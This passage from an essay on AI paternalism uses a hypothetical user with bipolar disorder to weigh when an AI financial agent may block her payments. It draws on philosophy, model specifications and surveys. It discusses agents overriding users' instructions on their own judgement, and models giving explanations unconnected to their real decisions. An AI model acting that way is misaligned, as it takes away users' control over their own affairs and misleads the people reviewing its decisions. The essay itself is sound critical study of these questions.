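A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone understands her weakness and has chosen a suitable remedy. People who have been through several manic episodes are in a better position to judge this than gym members, because they have seen what they do when manic and the harm it causes. Jessica, for example, had been admitted to hospital four times before she wrote her document. This supports Standing and Lawlor's proposal to allow contracts only for people who have relapsed before. Before Mara chooses a limit, her agent could similarly show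 her what she spent on past bad nights. A delay is also safer for her than a fine, because she keeps her money if the limit turns out to be badly designed.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has had a feature that lets users authorise one kind of intervention in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user nominates one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings.
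2. The nominee gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Otherwise the feature stays off.
3. An automated system looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds one, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, ideally within an hour.
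6. If they think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

The contact learns from the message that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, and is asked to check in. The message contains no transcript or details of the chat. The contact gets a link to advice on difficult conversations but no power over the user's account.

This is a good design for disclosing something sensitive. The user chooses the contact, who agrees to the role beforehand. Human review should catch some of the false alarms that any detector of a rare condition will produce. The warning also lets the user speak to the contact first, which may be easier than getting an unexpected call from them.

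Trusted Contact isn't a Ulysses contract, though, because users can remove their contact at any time. Someone who sees the warning and doesn't want her brother to know could delete him in the settings while the reviewers are still at work. She would then be withdrawing OpenAI's permission to alert him in the situation where she had earlier most wanted it to hold.

OpenAI was probably right to accept this weakness. A contact may turn out to be abusive, or the friendship may end, and a user who couldn't remove that person would be worse off than one who had never named anybody. OpenAI could instead delay removal for a day after a warning, but some users would then stop confiding in ChatGPT or never turn the feature on. The feature also helps only people willing to name someone while they are well enough to think about it. It wouldn't help Mara at 3 a.m., since she wants to buy into a restaurant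 and hasn't mentioned self-harm.

### Advance statements for chatbots

Morrin and colleagues (2025) propose something closer to a psychiatric directive in *Delusions by design?*, which responds to reports that chatbots had encouraged delusions in some users, particularly those already vulnerable to psychosis. They suggest that people with psychotic disorders could use digital advance statements, regular check-ins, safeguards for getting further help, and personalised instructions to the AI.

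MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here's How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves* describes what such an instruction might contain. A user and her clinician would record the content of her past delusions, the themes that tend to recur and her early warning signs. She would give the AI permission to intervene gently if the pattern returned. She could also write a message for the AI to show her when she seemed to be losing touch with reality.

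The message is appealing because it would use her own words instead of a company's standard warning. The record of past delusions could also help the model detect signs that a general detector would miss. If Mara once believed that a chef was sending her coded instructions through his menus, a question about menus might deserve more attention from her agent than from another person's.

The same record could lead a chatbot to mistake a real complaint for a symptom, since a patient who once had delusions about her neighbours may later have a real dispute with one of them. Morrin and colleagues wrote that researchers urgently needed to test these tools and design them with patients and clinicians. There don't seem to be any published results from such a trial yet, so nobody knows whether the instructions prevent relapses or how often they lead a chatbot to insult people who are well.

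This kind of instruction also isn't binding if the user can edit it. For example, a woman who comes to believe that her psychiatrist is spying on her may well delete an instruction that the psychiatrist helped her write.

### An instruction Mara might leave

Mara's night-time limit applies whether or not she is ill. In March she could write a different instruction that applies only when her own warning signs appear:

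> This instruction runs from 1 March to 31 August. It applies if my watch shows less than four hours' sleep on three nights in a week, and in the same week I order payments of more than 2,000 pounds in total to people or businesses I haven't paid before. When that happens, hold any payment over 1,000 pounds for 48 hours, and tell me at once that you're holding it and why. Then call my sister. Tell her only that the signs I listed have appeared. If she speaks to me and thinks I'm well, she can release the payment early. If she doesn't release it, or you can't reach her, the payment goes through after 48 hours unless I cancel it. Don't hold the same payment twice. Rent, bills, food and medicine are exempt. I can cancel this instruction at any time, but it stays in force for 48 hours after I do.

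The trigger is clear because software can count hours and pounds, whereas "If I seem manic" would have left the agent to make the diagnosis. The sleep condition also means that the agent doesn't treat the payment alone as proof that Mara is unwell. But the trigger could still go off when she is well, if a new baby keeps her awake in the same week that she pays a builder, or miss a manic episode because she left her watch in a drawer. She should choose signs that came before her past episodes and rarely appeared between them.

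Mara's sister, who knows her and can hear her voice, provides independent confirmation. In the Dutch case, a sister noticed a relapse before the professionals did, which is a good reason to involve Mara's sister. But she may also dislike Mara's friend or hope to inherit the money, so the instruction lets her shorten the hold but not extend it. If she believes Mara is seriously ill, she can still call a doctor.

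The instruction is narrow in what it stops and discloses. Mara can still pay for everyday needs, and her sister doesn't learn about the restaurant unless Mara tells her. The instruction applies to any large payment to a new recipient, whatever the agent thinks of the purpose.

Six months is a reasonable term for a first version, because Mara's circumstances will change and she may forget to cancel it. In September the agent can ask her, at a calm time, whether to renew it. If the agent has held a payment, they can review what happened, much as Scholten recommends after psychiatric treatment.

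Mara has to wait 48 hours for the payment to go through, so she may miss her friend's offer, as she might if her night-time limit had a notice period. More seriously, she may still be manic when the hold ends, and the payment will then go through. The instruction gives her sister and her doctor two days to help, but it can't protect the money if neither acts.

A longer hold would protect Mara's savings better but would do more damage if her watch were wrong. The instruction could instead let a doctor extend the hold for a week at a time after examining her and finding that she lacks capacity. That would be closer to the Dutch system and would share its risk that the doctor comes too late.

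The agent also needs a rule about when Mara can write such instructions, since she might write one while manic, or a partner who wanted to control her money might dictate one to her. The agent should therefore apply a new instruction only after Mara has confirmed it on another day. If the instruction would tie up a large part of her money, someone neutral should talk to her alone first, as the researchers in Bochum recommend for psychiatric directives.

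### Who can release her

The sailors who tied Ulysses up could see the rocks, and could have untied him if the ship had started to sink. Mara's agent can see only the parts of her life that are in its records. Yet if her earlier instruction is to bind her, the agent has to disobey the person it works for, even though she is awake and may be right.

An agent built on a language model might not maintain the hold for long, because Mara can argue with it. She could say, as Jessica did, that she was depressed when she wrote the instruction. She could claim that her sister has already agreed, or that her watch is broken. The model may accept a bad argument, but if it ignored all such claims, it would ignore true ones too. It would be safer to put the hold in ordinary payment software that the model can't override. The agent could still talk to Mara and pass on what she says, but talking to it wouldn't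 release the money.

This makes the restriction stronger, so mistakes are more serious. Suppose Mara's brother has had an accident abroad and the hospital requires 5,000 pounds before it will operate. She hasn't slept for three nights because she has been on the phone to him. Every condition in her instruction is met, and none of her exemptions covers the payment. The Philippine bank let customers withdraw their locked savings early for medical emergencies, and its staff could look at a hospital bill and use their judgement.

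Mara needs someone who can do the same for her. Her sister is the obvious choice but may be asleep or on the same flight to the hospital, so the instruction should name a second person. The bank or the company that runs the agent should also have staff who can lift the hold at any hour if neither answers. Mara has to be able to reach all of them without going through the agent. Otherwise a fault in the agent could both cause the hold and prevent anyone from hearing about it.

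She should also choose these people in advance and rule out anyone who stands to gain from the payment. If she could appoint someone new at 3 a.m., she would appoint the friend with the restaurant. The staff don't know her, so they would need a different rule from the one her relatives follow. They could ask for evidence of an emergency, but they shouldn't ask whether the payment is wise.

Mara may be able to log in to her bank and make the transfer herself, in which case the agent's hold wouldn't stop her. A hold binds her only if the bank enforces it on every way of moving money out of the account, and a bank can do that without AI. The agent could then be left with the tasks that don't require it to disobey her: noticing the signs she listed, telling her about them, and calling her sister.

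## What authority an AI has to intervene

Mara's sister can release a held payment because Mara gave her that role. An agent that blocks a payment without Mara's instruction has only its own judgement to rely on. Even if it is right that Mara is manic tonight, or that she would agree to the block if she knew about the rent, the agent may still lack standing, meaning the right to settle the matter rather than just hold an opinion about it.

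### Expertise without authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argued against the old idea that the wisest should rule, objecting, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The idea's defenders infer that some people should be in charge because they know better than others what a country should do, which Estlund called the expert/boss fallacy. Similarly, your doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to remove food from your fridge.

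Estlund thought power over people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Claims to superior wisdom usually fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Claims to know more about narrow factual matters pass more easily. Most people could accept that an agent reads a set of accounts better than Mara, but few would agree that it knows how much her friendship is worth.

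Estlund did allow for authority without actual consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger objects that he never agreed to take orders from her. Estlund held that the passenger must obey anyway, because refusing her authority would be wrong. This argument doesn't give Mara's agent authority over her, because the passenger has a duty to the injured, whereas Mara wrongs nobody by refusing to let software decide what she does with her own savings.

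Joseph Raz was more willing to base authority on good judgement. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority normally exists to serve the people subject to it. On this view, an adviser has authority over Mara if following the adviser's directions would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than working things out herself would. Authority therefore varies with the person and the topic. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if everyone else was. An agent that knows every tax deadline could have authority over Mara about when to file her return.

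Raz added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a slightly better one. The restaurant is a mixed case. Mara has good reason to trust the agent on whether the business is solvent, but deciding whether to stand by her friend is much more like choosing a spouse.

Somebody has to decide which matters belong in which group, though, and if the agent decides, it sets the limits of its own authority. Raz's theory also mainly explains when Mara ought to follow directions, and we need a further argument to show that anyone may force her to. She may be foolish to ignore an excellent financial adviser, but that doesn't entitle him to lock her account.

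### Treating a person's will as decisive

Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) explains what is objectionable about an agent that takes over because it is right. On her account, I act paternalistically if I regard my judgement as better than yours and therefore substitute it for yours on something that is legitimately yours to control, even if I'm not acting for your good. An agent that redirected Mara's money to a better-run restaurant to feed more people would therefore be paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense, though not by Gerald Dworkin's definition.

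Courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call this paternalistic because it protects people from their own bargains. Shiffrin replied that a court can refuse for a different reason, because it doesn't want to help one person exploit another. An AI company can make a similar argument when its model refuses to explain how to commit suicide, since the company may not want to take part in a death. It can't make this argument if the model refuses only because it rates the user's judgement below its own.

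Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) distinguishes two ways of letting someone's wishes decide. Suppose the agent weighs the considerations for and against the payment, gives Mara's wish great weight, and pays because her wish tips the balance. Groll would call her will substantively decisive. He would call it structurally decisive if her wish settled the question, so that the agent didn't weigh her good against it at all.

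Both agents pay tonight. If the restaurant's debts were twice as large, the agent that weighs Mara's wishes against her interests might refuse, while the other would warn her and pay. Mara can't rely on an agent that obeys her only when her wishes outweigh its estimate of her interests. Groll thought paternalism fails to give a person's will the structural authority it is due, which is the authority to settle a matter instead of being weighed against her interests. If mania has deprived someone of capacity, her will may not be due this authority, so his account leaves room for soft paternalism.

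### Kind power that nobody checks

Philip Pettit raised a worry that applies even to an AI agent that never blocks anything. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, whether or not that person does so. On this view, even a slave whose master is kind is unfree. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who can do almost anything she likes, but only because her husband lets her.

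If an agent can block any payment it considers unwise, Mara depends on its goodwill in the same way. She may start wording her orders to sound calm, or avoid shopping at night. The company could also make the agent stricter with an overnight update, and she might find out only when a payment failed.

Pettit did not object to interference that the person controls. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he described someone who gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it tonight and he refuses, he interferes with her, but on her terms. Mara's night-time limit with a notice period works the same way. Because she set the limit, the agent has an authority to enforce it that accuracy or kindness could never give it.

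### The case for a reliable AI

A defender of intervention can reply that a rescuer needs no authority. Mill's bystander held no office when he pulled a man off the unsafe bridge. If Mara's choice is nonvoluntary, stopping it doesn't overrule her will, so the agent doesn't need authority over her. On this view, the agent's freedom to act depends on its reliability, and an agent that recognises mania better than any police officer should be at least as free to act as the officer.

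Insisting on human control could also do harm. Suppose that of every 1,000 people whose payments an agent holds, 990 are choosing nonvoluntarily and 10 are not. If the company requires human review of every hold, and the reviewers judge 90% of cases correctly, they will release the payments of 9 of the 10 people who should never have been stopped. They will also release the payments of 99 people who needed protection, exposing them to the losses the agent had prevented.

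This is a strong argument, and anyone who demands human review should admit that review can have this downside. But the figure of 990 needs evidence. The agent's own reports can't establish how often it is right, so independent people have to examine at least a sample of the holds, and clinicians often disagree about such cases.

An agent also can't work out from accurate estimates alone how sure it must be before it acts, since the threshold rule requires a judgement about values. Even if it correctly estimated a 30% chance that Mara is manic, it would still need someone to tell it whether 30% is enough.

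The rescue argument best supports intervention in the first few minutes. Like the bystander, the agent may hold the payment long enough to warn Mara and ask whether she is well and wants to go ahead. If she says yes, she and the agent disagree about whether her will counts, and permission to rescue doesn't include the right to settle that dispute. The agent's reliability is a good reason to give it that right, but the right has to come from Mara or from a law that binds them both, as a doctor's power to detain a patient comes from law.

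### What developers tell their models

AI companies have already made some of these decisions in public documents about how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic issued in January 2026, sets out the values that Askell and Carlsmith want the company's models to have. OpenAI announced the newest version of its counterpart, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). This version is organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

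Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) is therefore still a reasonable guide to how the rules work.

| Model | Rule | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Respect legal but dangerous choices, after voicing any concern | Sovereignty |
| Claude | Attend to users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic" | Welfare |
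| Claude | Accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" | Hypothetical consent |
| OpenAI's models | Follow users' instructions, within limits | Sovereignty |
| OpenAI's models | Refuse or restrict help in categories such as self-harm | Preventing harm |
| OpenAI's models | Take extra care on risky topics with users under 18 | Soft paternalism, with age standing in for capacity |

Mara's restaurant fits the first rule almost exactly, because Askell and Carlsmith give "a risky personal venture" as an example. Claude may express concern, but "this is the person's decision to make". In Groll's terms, this makes her will structurally decisive. Elsewhere, they list autonomy among many values for Claude to weigh, including individual wellbeing, and treat consent as one factor in how much a possible harm should count. They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe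 or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. A model could read these passages as permission to refuse a transfer that would ruin her. The passage about personal ventures is the better guide because it is more specific, but the document leaves the model to judge how to resolve the conflict.

The rule about flourishing has a similar problem. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to impose its own idea of the good, so they tell it to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. This is useful where that wisdom is fairly uniform, such as in condemning flattery and manipulation, but less useful to Mara's agent, because the same wisdom recommends both standing by friends and not lending them money.

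The rule about reliance makes only modest use of hypothetical consent. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, so Claude can write the code without one unless she has said she wants to improve. Claude has to guess what she would endorse, but it doesn't override anything she has asked for.

Askell and Carlsmith also use hypothetical consent to restrict the model. They define deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. If Claude wrongly predicts that someone would object, it usually refrains from misleading her. That is a much safer mistake than blocking her payment because it wrongly predicts that she would agree.

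OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command. In the 2025 version, rules from OpenAI come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Defaults come last, and even an implicit preference can override them. OpenAI makes as many rules as possible defaults, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

When two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence, so a user can override their own Ulysses contract. Mara's limit in March and her order in June both come from a user, so a model that followed the rule literally would make the payment. For the limit to hold, the developer of her banking app would have to include it in the developer's instructions, which rank higher. The 2026 update revised the chain of command, so newer models may handle such a case differently.

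The exception for self-harm depends on what the user asks for, not on whether she is choosing freely. It therefore goes further than soft paternalism, unless we presume that every such request is nonvoluntary, and Feinberg gave up that presumption about suicide. OpenAI has other reasons for the exception. It can't tell a patient with a considered wish to die from a teenager in a crisis, and its stated goals include protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. Shiffrin's argument about not wanting to take part may be the best defence, but it would justify only refusing to help, not reporting the user or locking her out.

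OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants models to follow the chain of command, rather than simply do what they judge best, even where some people would disagree with the result. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The article also makes a point close to Estlund's, that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but doesn't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make.

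OpenAI is still at the top of the chain, however. It argues that published rules constrain it because it has to make any change openly. Users and critics can then object, which is a check, but a weak one by Pettit's standard, because the company doesn't have to act on their objections.

### What people accept

Most people seem to share the philosophers' reluctance to let someone take over merely because they are right. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 8,004 Americans. Each participant learned that a real person was about to turn down a safe 4 dollars for a gamble that paid either 10 dollars or nothing, with equal chances. They also learned that the person was mistaken about the odds and would have preferred the safe payment if they had known the true ones. Some participants could correct the mistake, while others could take away the choice and impose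 the safe payment. The researchers carried out one in five of the participants' decisions.

| Why the person was mistaken | Would inform the person | Would remove the choice |
|---|---|---|
| They had miscalculated the odds | 85.9% | 33.5% |
| Someone had given them wrong information | 87.5% | 30.0% |

This tests hypothetical consent under ideal conditions, since participants didn't have to guess what the informed person would want. Participants who could only remove the choice could not correct the mistake, and about two thirds of them let the person go ahead with it. Republicans decided much as other participants did.

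Some of these people may have refused because they thought the gamble was better, as it pays 5 dollars on average. In a second experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore had another group pick an option for the person and didn't let them leave the choice open. About 70% picked the safe payment. Comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that 34% of people want the person to get the option that person would prefer, but won't take away the person's freedom to choose to make that happen. Another 35% would impose that option. About 18% favored the gamble even though they knew the person wouldn't, replacing the person's preferences with their own.

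People might be more willing to take over when someone's life savings are at stake. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries for *Paternalism Across the World*. They found a general preference for soft paternalism over hard, but attitudes differed strikingly both between and within countries.

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, reports a field study of 305 people's attitudes to AI assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, which here seems to mean proactive help rather than Feinberg's test of voluntariness. But they consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they didn't always see such actions as reducing their autonomy. In a companion study of 272 people, *From Whether to How Much*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) found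 that people most often chose to delegate part of a task rather than all or none of it.

A company can use surveys like these to learn which defaults will upset the fewest customers. But the surveys can't give its agent authority over Mara, because they measure other people's willingness to accept an intervention, not hers.

### Who may define flourishing

If an AI is to protect people's long-term good, someone has to define that good. *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates for this role, but leaves open which of them has the standing to fill it. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals.

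It suggests a market in which users choose the values their AI follows. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, for instance. This would give Mara real authority over her agent, provided she could inspect the package and stop using it. It also suggests letting representative groups of citizens help write the rules. In an experiment with Anthropic, about a thousand people drafted principles for a model, which then showed less social bias than before and performed equally well on standard tests. OpenAI has also changed parts of its Model Spec after surveying the public, though it rejected some proposals.

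Citizens have a good claim to decide how long any agent may hold a payment, or what it must tell the customer, because such rules apply to everyone. But a majority can be as paternalistic as a company, so citizens have no better claim than OpenAI to decide whether Mara should value security above friendship.

An alternative is to build AI that helps people work out for themselves what they want. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma. People who refuse AI help may find modern life too complicated to manage, while those who accept it may end up following priorities someone else built in, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He thinks nudging people towards good choices becomes dangerous when a few AI systems do it to everyone. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar reason for making Claude wary of promoting its own views. Koralus proposes that AI should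 ask Socratic questions and leave the answers open.

Sunstein replies to critics of nudging that some influence is inevitable, since every choice has to be presented in some form. An AI agent, for example, has to mention either the rent or the restaurant's good reviews first. Koralus answers that many changes in wording make no measurable difference, and that an influence nobody designed is not a policy, just as an old city can have streets without a planner. This is a good answer for undesigned influences, such as sunny weather, but a weaker one for AI agents, which do have designers.

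Questions can steer people too. "What will you live on if it closes?" and "How will you feel if he loses everything?" push Mara in opposite directions. Asking both is fairer than asking only one, and the agent must be willing to act on whatever she decides. *Positive Alignment* also proposes that AI help groups discuss their disagreements. If Mara wants, her agent could do this on a small scale by arranging for her, her sister and her friend to go through the accounts together in the morning.

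### Notice, explanation, appeal and human review

Sometimes an agent will hold a payment anyway, because the law requires it or because Mara asked it to. Four safeguards would then make its power less arbitrary.

Notice means that the agent tells her at once that it has not paid, so she can use another bank or call her friend. People often resist restrictions, which psychologists call reactance, but *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* warns that they may not notice, and so never resist, a restriction hidden inside an opaque AI system. Notice matters most for interventions that leave no obvious trace. Askell and Carlsmith require Claude to be open about not helping, but don't require it to give its reasons.

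Without an explanation, Mara knows the payment has stopped but not what to dispute. If the agent says it held the money because she has slept four hours since Sunday, she can answer that she has a new baby. The stated reason has to be the one that produced the decision. This is easy to guarantee for a written rule but much harder for a language model, which can produce a plausible explanation that played no part in what it did. A public specification also helps because, as OpenAI points out, it lets people tell whether a behavior is a mistake or a policy.

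With an appeal, her answer could change the result. A different model or a person has to review the decision, or the same error may recur, and the review has to finish before her friend's offer closes at eight. A company could meet that deadline by using a second, independent model and sending only the unresolved cases to people.

A human reviewer can notice what the records leave out and has to answer for the decision. OpenAI's Trusted Contact uses human review before alerting anyone. But review also means that a stranger reads about Mara's finances, and a reviewer with three hundred cases to finish may approve whatever the agent recommends. Reviewers should therefore see Mara's side of the case before the agent's recommendation, and the company should publish how often they overturn the agent's recommendations.

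If the company employs the reviewers, it is still judging its own conduct. Mara should be able to complain to an outside body, such as an ombudsman with the power to order compensation. A complaint would take months and wouldn't save her friend's offer, but compensation orders would make wrongful holds expensive for the company.
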